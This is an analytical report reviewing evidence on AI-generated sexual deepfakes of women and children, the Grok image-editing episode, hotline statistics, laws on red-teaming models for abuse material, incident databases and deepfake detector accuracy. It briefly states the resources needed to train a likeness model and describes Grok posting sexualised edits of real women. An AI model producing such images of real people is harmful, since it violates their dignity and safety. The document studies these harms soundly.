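Most of the adapted models use a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The user adds a small set of new parameters to an open-weight image generator, such as Stable Diffusion or Flux, and trains only the new parameters, using pictures of the person. This needs far less memory than retraining the whole generator. According to guides that Hawkins and colleagues found, it takes about 20 pictures, 15 minutes and a powerful consumer graphics card.

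On Civitai, 34,439 models were tagged "Celebrity", and users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and the end of 2024. Uploads rose sharply in August 2024, when Flux came out, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The tag was used loosely, as more than 1,000 of the models also had a tag referring to Instagram, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 followers there.

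Hawkins and colleagues also examined a smaller group of Stable Diffusion and Flux models by hand. Of the 2,083 that depicted real people, 96% depicted women. (The match with Deeptrace's 96% is a coincidence, since that figure is the pornographic share of videos.)

It is unclear how many of these models people use to make sexual images. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy" and only 0.2% had the tag "nude", but Civitai's rules banned sexual images of real people on the site, so uploaders had a reason to avoid sexual tags. The rules did not clearly ban the models themselves, as long as the sample pictures were tame. Hawkins and colleagues didn't run any of the models, for ethical reasons, and a download doesn't show what the user went on to make. The 15 million downloads are good evidence of demand for fake pictures of real women, but weaker evidence of how many of those pictures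 are sexual.

Supplying the models was partly a hobby. One user had uploaded 975 of them, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Uploaders received about $1,500 in tips in total.

Others do this work for money. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces* identified 593 offers of AI-made sexual content on Fiverr, a website where freelancers sell services. Of these, 82.8% included features that could be used to make deepfakes, and some sellers would train a custom model for the buyer. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined in 2025. However, over half of the offers were aimed at people who sell content on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for pornography. Many of those buyers may want an invented performer or pictures of themselves, so not all 593 offers should be counted as services for abuse.

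### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

In late December 2025, X introduced a feature that let people edit any picture on the network with Grok, the chatbot of its parent company xAI, without the consent of the person who had posted it. For a few weeks, users could make sexualized pictures this way without going to a nudify site. They replied to women's photographs with requests to put the women in a bikini or transparent clothing, and the edited picture appeared publicly under the original post.

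Someone who uses a nudify site to humiliate a woman has to make the picture and then find a way to spread it. On X, a single request both made the picture and posted it where her followers could see it.

The New York Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million images Grok posted in nine days were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images of women, men and children in 11 days.

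These estimates can't be converted into a number of victims. "Sexualised" is broader than "nude" and includes people in underwear or swimwear. The campaign group also didn't look at the requests behind the images, so some may have shown invented people, or users who had asked for an edit of themselves. Even if only one image in a hundred showed a real woman who had not consented, there would have been tens of thousands of such images in less than two weeks.

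On January 9, the company restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers but left other ways of using Grok open. On January 14, X announced that it would stop all users, including subscribers, from using Grok to edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It said it would also block the generation of such images where they are illegal.

Governments had begun to act by then. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January, California's attorney general announced one on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. ISD counts the controversy among the significant shifts in the market for these images, along with the growth of nudify tools and the arrival of open-weight video generators.

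### Harm to victims

Lazard and colleagues reviewed 64 articles, mostly from psychology and other social sciences, on deepfakes and violence against women. Victims in these studies suffered damage to their reputations, relationships, and physical and mental health, including anxiety and depression. But few studies had examined victims' experiences directly, and much of the wider literature deals with intimate images in general. The evidence shows that the harm can be serious, but not how often it is serious, how long it lasts, or whether a fake typically hurts less than a real image.

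A fake sexual image may hurt a victim almost as much as a real one. Friends or employers may believe it is real. Even if they don't, the victim knows that they have seen it, and she can't be sure that every copy is gone. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Deeptrace that such videos can make it hard "to stay online, get or keep a job, and feel safe".

Sexual deepfakes also affect women who have never been targeted. Lazard and colleagues report that women change what they do online to avoid becoming victims. They also note that people often blame and stigmatise victims of this kind of abuse, which gives victims a reason to keep quiet.

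Sexual gratification is only part of the motive. ISD studied requests for sexual deepfakes and online discussions about them, and found that many people wanted to humiliate the woman depicted or have power over her. Some posted the pictures publicly to do as much damage as possible and attract others. This evidence comes from people who post where researchers can read it, and those who make pictures only for themselves may have different motives.

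### Abusive partners

Bengio and colleagues say that partner abuse with sexual deepfakes disproportionately affects women, citing a 2019 law review article and a 2023 paper on deepfakes and harm to women. Neither source is a survey of how often this abuse happens.

The claim is still plausible. A partner or former partner usually has plenty of photographs of the victim and knows whose opinion matters to her, such as her parents, her employer or a family court. As in blackmail by strangers, an abuser no longer needs a real intimate picture to make threats. The victim may also find it harder to convince others that a picture is fake, because people would expect a partner to have real ones.

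### Women in politics and journalism

Politicians and journalists are obvious targets for what Bengio and colleagues class as defamation, because many pictures of them are online, they depend on public trust, and they have opponents.

The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, searched deepfake sites in 2024 for members of the US Congress. It found more than 35,000 mentions of non-consensual intimate images depicting 26 members, 25 of whom were women. The figure counts mentions rather than separate images. Many of the people who make or watch this material may have no political aim.

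"Defamation" also describes only part of the problem. In the ordinary sense, a picture defames someone if it leads people to believe something false about them. Many sexual deepfakes appear on sites that openly advertise them as fake, so they deceive few visitors. They can still degrade the woman they show, and they can deceive people once someone reposts them without saying they are fake.

Lazard and colleagues list the use of deepfakes to silence women in politics, outspoken feminists and LGBTQ+ people as a subject that needs research, so the evidence that deepfakes do silence people is mostly individual testimony. In April 2018, a pornographic video with the face of Rana Ayyub, an Indian investigative journalist, spread on WhatsApp and social media. She later wrote that the attack had put her in hospital and that she had become much more cautious about what she posted online.

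## What is known about AI-generated sexual images of children?

Child sexual abuse material is sexual imagery of minors, and in the UK and many other countries it is illegal even if AI generated it. Bengio and colleagues report that known incidents are increasing but that the overall prevalence is unclear. Hotlines have since published new figures, but most are counts of files or reports, which can't be converted into a number of children.

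### Abuse images in a training dataset

The 2026 report's finding about abuse images in training data comes from David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university research group. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, searched LAION-5B, an open dataset that developers had used in part to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. (CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material.)

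Most American institutions may not legally view such material, even to verify it, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Thiel's team therefore relied mainly on hash matching, in which software computes a digital fingerprint, or hash, of each picture and compares it with those of images that child protection organisations have confirmed as abuse. Other software suggested further candidates, and outside bodies verified many of them.

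Thiel found "many hundreds" of known abuse images in an index of some 5.8 billion images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, they came from a wide range of sources, including mainstream social media and popular adult video sites. The number is a minimum, because hash matching detects only images that are already on a list.

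The Stanford group thought the images probably made AI tools better able to produce harmful output, Fortune (2023) reported. That is plausible, but the search covered only the dataset and did not test what any model had learned from it. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, replied that it had filtered the data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

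LAION, the non-profit that published the dataset, took it offline. Gupta (2024) found a notice on its website in early January 2024 saying that a safety review was under way. In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. Neither step could remove existing copies or change models that developers had already trained. The dataset was also hard to clean because it linked to pictures across the web that no central body hosted.

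### What the American reports contain

US companies that learn of suspected abuse material must report it to the CyberTipline, a service of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 AI-related reports for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and 1.5 million for 2025. Most of the 2025 reports had nothing to do with AI-generated images, so the twentyfold increase from 2024 does not measure growth in those images.

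| Subject of the report | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected abuse material in training data, from Amazon AI Services | 1.1 million |
| Users working on an existing abuse file with an AI tool | over 145,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | over 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material | over 30,000 |
| Abuse material in training data, from other companies | over 12,000 |
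| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | over 7,000 |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | over 3,000 |

Amazon had scanned its training data for known abuse images and reported the matches. It told Bloomberg that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material and that its deliberately loose matching produced many false positives. The reports contained neither the files nor their hashes, so the police could not act on them. The head of the CyberTipline calls Amazon's volume of reports "really an outlier" in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's investigation.

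In July 2025, the New York Times reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in half a year. The article presented them as a surge in AI-generated images, and it took six months for the truth to come out. Pfefferkorn points out in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that 380,000 of the reports came from Amazon, and that a press release for a US Senate bill had cited the article.

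Part of the problem was the reporting form, which has a single box for "Generative AI". Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues had already interviewed staff at AI companies, other online services and NCMEC for a Stanford study published in May 2025. They learned that companies tick the box for different reasons. One company may tick it after finding an old photograph in its training data, and another after catching a user asking for a new image. The interviews can't show how often each reason applies.

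Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated abuse material were "very low-volume". That now looks too reassuring. NCMEC's later *2025 CyberTipline Report* lists more than 182,000 reports, excluding Amazon's, that concerned people possessing, making or trying to make such material. These were still less than 1% of the 21.3 million reports of all kinds, and in most of them the user had put an existing abuse file into an AI tool.

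NCMEC's staff also label the files themselves, which gives a more reliable count. Between January 2023 and December 2025, they classed more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated. The companies that sent in the files had labelled only about 11,000 as AI-generated, so company labels don't reliably show how much of this material there is. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 identified victims, and in many of these cases the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. This count is also a minimum, because it leaves out children whom investigators haven't identified.

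### What the British hotline counts

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assess each image or video against UK law. The IWF's main AI figures cover only realistic material. The table combines figures from three IWF publications, *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* and *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). The approximate figures for 2024 follow from the 14% increase the IWF reports for images and videos combined.

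| What IWF counted | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing AI-generated material | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| Still images | about 7,000 | 4,586 | down about 35% |
| Videos | 13 | 3,443 | up more than 260-fold |
| Images and videos together | about 7,000 | 8,029 | up 14% |

People can therefore find either a dramatic or a reassuring trend in the 2025 figures. The rise in videos is probably the most informative change, because it is far too large to be explained by counting methods and coincided with the arrival of much better video generators.

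In October 2026, IWF announced that it had found more AI-generated images in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports 6,310 images for the first half of 2026 and 4,512 for 2025, slightly below the 4,586 in IWF's annual data. Comparing with 2025 makes the increase look larger because that was a low year for still images. The total for the first six months of 2026 was still below the total for all of 2024, although the monthly rate was much higher.

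AI-generated images made up 1% of the abuse images on which IWF took action in 2025. AI-generated videos made up about 5% of the 63,682 criminal videos in IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025*. IWF placed 65% of the AI-generated videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43% of other videos. Girls appeared in 97% of the AI-generated images, but some children appear many times, so the percentage of victims who are girls may differ.

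These counts depend on where analysts look, what people report to them and whether the analysts recognise an image as synthetic. The IWF says that AI-generated images used to look polished, but that many now resemble ordinary, imperfect photographs. Analysts have presumably counted some of these as real photographs, which would make the AI figures too low.

### Reports and surveys of children

Children under 18 in the UK can use a service called Report Remove to have sexual images of themselves blocked online. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports about images that the child believed to be fake, more than the 397 it received in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Those 397 were about a fifth of all 1,894 reports the service received in 2025.

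IWF took action on fewer of them. IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* gives 268 such reports for the first half of 2026 and 221 for 2025. These numbers are closer to a count of victims than the number of files is, but they include images made with ordinary editing software. They leave out children who don't know about the image, have never heard of the service or are too ashamed to use it.

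Surveys can reach some of those children. The United Nations panel's estimate of 1.2 million victims in 11 countries comes from research by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and its partners, who asked children about the previous year. The estimate is far larger than any hotline's figure, as one would expect if most victims never contact a hotline. But children can't always tell whether a picture was made with AI or ordinary editing, and an estimate for those 11 countries is weak evidence about Britain or the United States.

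### Incidents in schools

Some offenders are children, such as pupils who use nudify apps on classmates. NCMEC is tracking such cases across the United States. The pictures may spread only through private messages between pupils, where hotline analysts would never see them.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a study by Wei and colleagues in which 17 US educators expressed increasing concern about AI-generated intimate images in schools. The educators can describe the problem in useful detail, including what makes it hard for teachers to handle, but a group this small can't show how many schools have had a case. Educators who agree to discuss the subject may be unusually worried about it, and news coverage can raise concern even if incidents aren't increasing. Teachers also hear only about the cases that someone reports to them.

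A confidential survey of a representative sample of pupils, repeated each year with the same questions, would give a better estimate. The questions would need to separate pupils who had been targeted from those who had only heard of a case, because a whole school can know about a single incident.

### Harm without deception

A sexual image of a child can do harm even if everyone who sees it knows that AI made it. For example, pupils can humiliate a classmate by sharing a fake nude of her around their school.

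Much of the material depicts real children. Some offenders make images of a child they know, and others make new images of someone whose abuse is already on record. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) mentions a web page linking to AI models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. Offenders continue to make abuse images of those victims long after the original abuse has ended.

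Offenders also use synthetic images to groom or blackmail children. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude picture and the offender responded with a fake one and a threat.

Synthetic images can also hinder the rescue of children. Investigators study abuse images partly to identify the child and find out whether the abuse is continuing. A realistic fake may lead them to search for a child who doesn't exist, and more material leaves less time for each case. The UK government says only that this "could affect" the identification of real victims, and the size of the effect is unknown.

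The argument for harm is less direct when an image resembles no real child. The UK government says such material normalises abuse, and the IWF says viewing it can increase the risk that someone goes on to abuse a child in person. Neither gives a measurement of these effects. The other harms don't depend on these effects, and investigators often can't tell at first whether a realistic image shows a real child.

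### Why detection is not enough

Proof that child abuse material is synthetic changes little, though such proof is a large part of the remedy for a forged video of a politician. A website has to remove the abuse image either way, and UK law treats a realistic AI-generated image the same way as a photograph.

Knowing that an image is synthetic can still help investigators decide which cases are urgent. But a detector that wrongly labels a photograph as synthetic could draw attention away from a child in danger. Even when the label is correct, a real child may be involved, since the image may be an altered picture of one.

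Hash matching, the main tool for finding known abuse images, can't recognise a newly generated image until someone has found it and an analyst has added its hash to a list. AI can produce new images much faster than analysts can add their hashes, which is a strong reason to stop models from generating them.

### The law on testing models

Developers usually test a model's safeguards by asking people to try to defeat them, a practice known as red teaming. With child abuse material, a successful test produces an illegal image. According to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025), UK law blocked companies from running such tests or exposed them to significant legal risk, so they couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

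American companies have the same problem. Arkansas law makes an exception for testing, but this gives no protection from stricter federal law, Tech Policy Press reports. It also reports that cleaning a model's training data may not be enough to prevent such output.

In January 2026, after the scandal over Grok's sexualised images, Pfefferkorn called in the New York Times for a federal "safe harbor" that would protect good-faith testers from prosecution. According to a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, current law fails to separate such testers from malicious users. The distinction is hard to draw because an exemption open to anyone who claims to be testing would also give offenders an excuse.

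The UK's Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, allows a minister to authorise organisations to test models for child abuse material, extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, and to give them a defence against prosecution. Testers aren't protected until the minister makes regulations and Parliament approves them.

The same Act makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply tools for generating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government says the offence is not meant for ordinary AI developers. The text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) still listed it as not in force in August 2026. Making or possessing the images themselves was already illegal.

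The testing defence allows testing but doesn't make it mandatory. The IWF wants the law to require companies to test their models before release. It also warns that AI-generated abuse imagery is still not illegal in every EU country, though a proposed directive would change that.

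## Why are there no reliable totals for these harms?

Many cases never come to light because some victims hide what happened, some don't realise that a criminal used AI, and some never learn that a fake of them exists. Estimates therefore come from partial records: news stories, complaints, surveys, and material that researchers find online. The International AI Safety Report 2026 calls the lack of comprehensive and reliable statistics a key evidence gap.

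These records also count different things. In September 2026, New York authorities shut down 12 websites that showed deepfake pornography of about 1,200 people. The shutdown would count as one case in a database of news events, 12 in a count of websites, and up to 1,200 in a survey of victims. A count of videos could be higher still. Each number could be correct, but adding or comparing them would make no sense.

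### Incident databases

The 2026 report's only chart of incidents over time shows how many events involving "content generation" appeared each month in the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, an OECD database. The number has risen significantly since 2021.

According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the monitor finds its cases through Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (AI led to harm), hazards (it plausibly could) and unrelated news. Another model writes a summary, adds labels such as the type of harm, and checks whether the event is already in the database. The OECD does not verify the articles. It also warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate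 entry, so a case that returns to the news at trial could be counted twice.

The label "content generation" covers much more than deepfakes and scams. In mid-September 2026, entries with this label on the OECD's *AIM* page included the New York websites, political deepfakes in Bosnia and Herzegovina, and fake videos of a Mexican influencer. They also included a warning from China's minister of state security, a study that compared language models to a virus, and a call by heads of AI companies to slow development. None of these six entries was mainly about fraud.

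Bengio and colleagues use both "events" and "incidents" to describe their chart, so it is unclear whether it includes hazards such as the Chinese minister's warning. Excluding hazards wouldn't remove every forecast. The entry *AI-Driven Scams Surge with Deepfakes and Realistic Impersonations in 2026* is about experts who expect more scams, but the software classed it as an incident because the article also mentioned existing losses.

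The OECD changed its method in November 2024, within the period the chart covers. Before then, according to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, a smaller model looked for sentences that linked two named entities, such as a company and its product, to an AI incident. Scams by unknown callers using unknown tools don't fit that pattern well, so the old method may have missed many of them.

In tests, 89% of the examples the old model flagged were incidents, and it found 90% of the incidents. But the test set had 245 incidents and only 94 other examples, while most real news isn't about AI incidents. The published rates imply that the model wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94. Those examples were deliberately difficult, so it probably made this mistake less often on ordinary news. It identified the type of harm correctly only 57% of the time.

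The OECD has been relabelling older entries with the new method. If that work was unfinished when Bengio and colleagues made their chart, part of the rise it shows could come from the change in method.

The monitor changed again in 2026. In June, the OECD's list of hazards still included a German system that alerts lifeguards to possible drownings and a Mexican student project to predict forest fires. By mid-September, the OECD mentioned a separate category for beneficial uses in its explanations of the labels, and such projects would presumably now go there. It had also begun to call the monitor an "automated media discourse monitor", which better describes what it measures.

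The whole database had about 16,133 entries at the end of June and 17,629 in mid-September. A few days later, the OECD showed only 17,048, presumably because it had merged or removed some. The database grew by about 19 or 12 entries a day over the summer, depending on which September total is used. The OECD adds that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, but that could mean journalists are writing more about AI in general.

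The chart in the 2026 report is therefore good evidence that news outlets report more events involving AI-generated content than they did in 2021. An increase in harm is a likely reason, since the tools have become cheaper and better, but the chart doesn't show how large that increase is.

The AI Incident Database, the other collection that Bengio and colleagues name, lets anyone submit a case for human editors to review, but most of its material still comes from news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) explains. The database's founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), notes that incidents with more news reports are typically more damaging or sensational. If a teenager quietly pays a blackmailer, the case is unlikely to appear in either database.

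The editors' own choices also affect the numbers. According to Atherton, they added 101 records in August to October 2025 and 148 in May to July 2026. The later batch includes 27 records on scams and related fraud and 12 on synthetic sexual imagery. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that it also contains a cluster from Kosovo because he had searched for older cases there. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The previous batch, which had 22 records on scams, included several fakes from Croatia and Bulgaria that dated from 2023 and 2024.

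Both databases depend heavily on news reports, so they tend to miss the same cases. A rise in both is therefore weaker confirmation than a rise in two independent sources would be.

### What editors cannot know

Even a case that reaches an editor can be hard to count. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents and describes several recurring problems.

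One reason there are no reliable totals is that a harm may have no clear beginning or end. In a long-running disinformation campaign, for example, individual fakes are part of a larger operation. An editor can record the campaign once or record each fake separately, and the choice could change a yearly total considerably.

A similar problem arises when one system harms many people in nearly the same way. A nudify app with thousands of victims could be counted as one incident or thousands. Paeth and colleagues describe a proposal to record such repeats as "variants" of a known incident, which would at least keep them separate from new kinds of harm.

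Editors also lack facts, because news stories may not identify the model or the number of people affected, and companies may not have kept the relevant logs. It can be impossible to establish whether the harm would have happened without AI. For a scam call, editors would need to know whether the victim would have believed an impostor who didn't use AI. Paeth and colleagues conclude that some information would be missing even if the law required companies to report incidents.

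### Complaints and police records

Complaints can include cases that never reach the news. But the FBI's loss totals for AI-related crime are based on complaints, so they include an AI-enabled fraud only if the victim notices the fraud, reports it, suspects AI and mentions it.

The number of recorded cases can change just because victims become more or less likely to report the crime. Suppose criminals use voice clones to defraud 10,000 people in each of two years. In the first year, 5% of the victims report it, so the police record 500 cases. In the second year, after a publicity campaign, 10% report it, so the police record 1,000.

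The number of complaints mentioning AI could also fall while voice-cloning scams increase, if the clones become so convincing that fewer victims suspect them.

Bengio and colleagues write that victims under-report because of embarrassment and fear of further harm. These reasons are plausible, but they come from the 2020 threat assessment by Europol and its partners. For the broader problem of under-reporting and unreliable statistics, Bengio and colleagues cite Paeth and colleagues, whose paper covers gaps in the records of known incidents and doesn't examine why victims stay silent. Neither source gives a reporting rate that could be used to estimate the number of victims from the number of complaints.

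Victims' reasons for not reporting probably differ between crimes. A blackmail victim may fear that the criminal will publish the picture, a company may worry about what customers will think of its security, and someone abused by a partner may fear retaliation. It would therefore be a mistake to apply a single correction for under-reporting, such as multiplying every total by ten.

### Surveys

Surveys can reach victims who never complained to anyone. But most respondents are not victims, so even a small share of mistaken answers can have a large effect on the estimate.

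In the ten-country survey, 2.2% of respondents said someone had made AI-generated intimate images of them. The next table uses that figure in an illustration with 10,000 respondents, and only the 2.2% comes from the survey. It assumes that about 1% of people answer "yes" by mistake, perhaps because they misread the question or think of an ordinary edited photograph, and that half of all victims don't know about the images.

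| Respondents | Number | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Victims who know about the images | 120 | Yes |
| People who say "yes" by mistake | 100 | Yes |
| Victims who don't know about the images | 120 | No |
| Everyone else | 9,660 | No |

In this example, the survey finds 220 victims, or 2.2%, but nearly half of those answers are wrong. The true number is 240, or 2.4%. The two errors almost cancel out here, but there is no reason to expect that in practice. The true figure would be 1.2% if every victim knew about the images, and 4.8% if only a quarter did.

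A 1% error rate is plausible, given that an average of 3.5% of respondents in Sippy and colleagues' UK survey said they remembered invented deepfakes. But remembering a video is different from saying that one has been a victim, so the 3.5% can't be used as a correction.

Some victims who know about the images will also say "no", because they are ashamed or don't trust the survey to stay confidential. Others may not take part at all. A larger sample reduces chance errors but doesn't fix any of this.

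### Counts of online content

Researchers and hotlines can count images, videos or websites without relying on victims to come forward. But they mostly can't reach pictures in private chats or on people's phones, and they may count the same picture more than once if it appears on many sites.

More searching can raise such a count even if people make no more fakes, and a successful police operation can lower it while the harm continues. After the New York seizures, a researcher counting public deepfake sites would find fewer, but users may have kept copies or moved to private groups.

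As fakes improve, analysts may also mistake a growing share of AI-generated images for photographs. British hotline analysts may already be making this mistake. The count would then miss more of these images, and it might stay flat even if the true number rises.

### Proposals for better measurement

Repeated surveys of victims would probably improve the evidence most. If researchers asked similar samples the same questions each year, a steady rate of mistaken answers would distort each year's estimate but matter less for the trend. In the illustration above, if the true number of victims doubled and the errors stayed the same, the survey result would rise from 2.2% to 3.4%, which would understate the growth but correctly show an increase.

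Such surveys need to be large. If the ten-country survey had about 1,600 respondents per country, 2.2% would be about 35 people in each. The figure in one country would have to rise by about half before researchers could be reasonably confident that the change wasn't due to chance. The surveys would also need to ask about the past year, because answers about whether something has ever happened are slow to reflect a decline. The two surveys that Bengio and colleagues use for adults were each run only once, so repeated measurement is still mostly a proposal.

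Adding a field for AI to crime records would be cheaper. The FBI has a basic version of this, counting complaints that mention AI. A better form would record a victim's suspicion that AI was used separately from an investigator's finding that it was. Without such distinctions the totals can mislead, as happened with the single "Generative AI" box on the American child-protection hotline's form.

Paeth and colleagues cite two laws passed in 2024 that make incident reporting mandatory: the EU's AI Act, which requires developers and deployers to report "serious" incidents, and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. Neither is designed to count scams or deepfakes. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on their own computer won't file a report, and the model's developer may never hear of the crime. Mandatory reporting could work better for misuse that companies detect on their own services.

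International bodies have also worked on a standard format to make different countries' records comparable. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) received formal approval in December 2024. The OECD planned to let people submit incidents in this format and to add court rulings and regulators' decisions to its monitor. As of mid-September 2026, the OECD still described the monitor as a tracker of media discourse, so news coverage was apparently its main source.

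## How well does detection software work?

Detection software now recognises most long English texts written by AI and rarely flags a human writer by mistake. It is much less dependable with pictures, sound and video, particularly when a fake comes from a generator that the software's developers hadn't seen. Published accuracy figures can hide this weakness, because researchers often test a detector on the same kind of material they trained it on.

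### From score to verdict

Developers usually build a detector by showing a neural network thousands of items labelled real or synthetic. The network adjusts its parameters until its output matches the labels as often as possible. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues explain that image generators often leave distinctive "fingerprints" in their pictures that a network can learn to detect. Other detectors measure specific features, such as blinking, head movements or whether the lips match the words.

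The detector gives each new item a score, for example between 0 and 1, and someone chooses a threshold above which an item counts as fake. A false positive is a real item that the detector flags as fake, and a false negative is a fake that it misses. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives, so a company can always lower one error rate by letting the other rise.

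Researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC, to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses has 0.5. A detector with an AUC below 0.5 tends to rate real items as more suspicious than fakes. Even a detector with a high AUC can give bad verdicts if its threshold is badly chosen.

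Pehlivanoglu and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which these networks were 83% to 100% accurate for images and 80% to 90% accurate for videos.

### Deepfake-Eval-2024

*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested detectors on material that people had found suspicious in 2024. Some of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit website where journalists, fact-checkers and later the general public could check files for AI manipulation. The rest included posts on X that other users had flagged. After the researchers removed duplicates, and images and videos without realistic faces, they had 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages.

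Seven people labelled the material. They looked for the original source, consulted fact-checking organisations and searched for signs of AI, such as malformed hands or lips slightly out of sync with the sound. They left out anything they couldn't classify.

Chandra and colleagues tested three open-source detectors for each type of material, and 22 commercial models from seven companies. Under their contracts, they couldn't reveal which company got which result. The open-source columns in the table show averages for the three detectors.

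| Material | Open-source AUC on the usual test sets | Open-source AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Best commercial AUC | Accuracy of that commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.79 | 78% |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.93 | 89% |
| Images | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 82% |

The 2026 report's "about 50% worse" comes from this comparison, in which the AUC of open-source detectors, used as their developers had released them, fell by about half. The figure doesn't cover commercial tools, and it doesn't mean that detectors make 50% more mistakes.

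The wording also understates the result. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so a detector whose AUC drops from almost 1 to about 0.5 has lost nearly all of its ability to tell real from fake.

Chandra and colleagues give two figures in their text that differ slightly from their table. They put the average falls at 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, but the video scores in the table work out at a fall of about 41%. They also give 0.58 as the highest AUC of any open-source detector, while the table has one at 0.63. Perhaps they updated the table and not the text. The open-source detectors did badly by either set of figures.

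Accuracy alone can make a useless detector look passable. One of the open-source image detectors flagged nearly every image as fake, including 99% of the real ones. Its accuracy was still 63%, because most of the images in the collection were fake.

The best commercial tools did much better, though none reached 90% accuracy. When the image tool in the table flagged an image as fake, it was right 99% of the time, but it missed 29% of the fakes. Accuracy also varied a lot between products. The second-best video tool was right 66% of the time and the third-best 59%.

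The audio result probably overstates how well the commercial tools work. When the labellers couldn't establish from other sources whether a voice was synthetic, they labelled it fake only if they could hear something wrong and at least two commercial detectors had flagged it. Commercial detectors therefore influenced some of the labels that Chandra and colleagues used to score them.

Chandra and colleagues put human analysts' accuracy at 90% or more, but they inferred this from how often their labellers agreed and didn't test any analysts. The head of the team rechecked about a tenth of the material and disagreed with 6.6% of the video labels, 7.9% of the audio labels and 9% of the image labels. Agreement doesn't prove that a label is correct, since both people could be wrong. The labellers could also search the web and set difficult items aside, so the comparison with software isn't fair.

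People mostly submit a file for checking when they can't tell whether it is real, so this collection is probably harder to classify than a typical day's social media posts. That makes the test more relevant to fact-checkers, because doubtful files are the ones they need help with.

### Why detectors fail on new material

**Unfamiliar generators.** A detector trained on the traces of one generator may find nothing in the output of another. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent detectors trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Their AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.94 on a different collection of face swaps and animated faces, but from 0.44 to 0.70 on clips from seven video generators released in 2025 and 2026. The detector that scored 0.94 on the face swaps and animated faces scored 0.50 on the clips.

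Newer training material helped detection, but unpredictably. Shykula and colleagues retrained one detector on clips from a single open-weight generator, and its AUC rose to at least 0.93 for three of the four commercial generators but stayed at about 0.70 for the fourth. Retraining on clips from a different open-weight generator instead made the average across all generators slightly worse. They didn't test any commercial detectors, whose developers can update the training data, so the best products may do better than these results suggest.

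Software and people miss different fakes. In a study by Shykula and colleagues, the clips that student viewers found hardest were among the easier ones for several detectors, which had AUCs of about 0.8 on them. A detector could therefore help a human reviewer even if it makes many mistakes.

Even a new speaker or a different room can lower a voice detector's performance. In *Warning*, Mai and colleagues therefore compared their listeners with two kinds of detector, one trained on recordings of the speaker in the test and one on other recordings.

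**Compression and picture quality.** Websites compress and resize uploaded files, which can blur the traces a detector needs. Compression can also distort training. If most of the real pictures are compressed and most of the fakes aren't, a detector may learn to recognise compression instead of signs of fakery. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports that later analysis found similar shortcuts, based on compression and resolution, in GenImage, a widely used test with millions of pictures. The paper also cites a benchmark in which simple changes to picture quality defeated most open-source detectors, and another in which leading detectors' accuracy fell towards chance on AI images that had fooled people.

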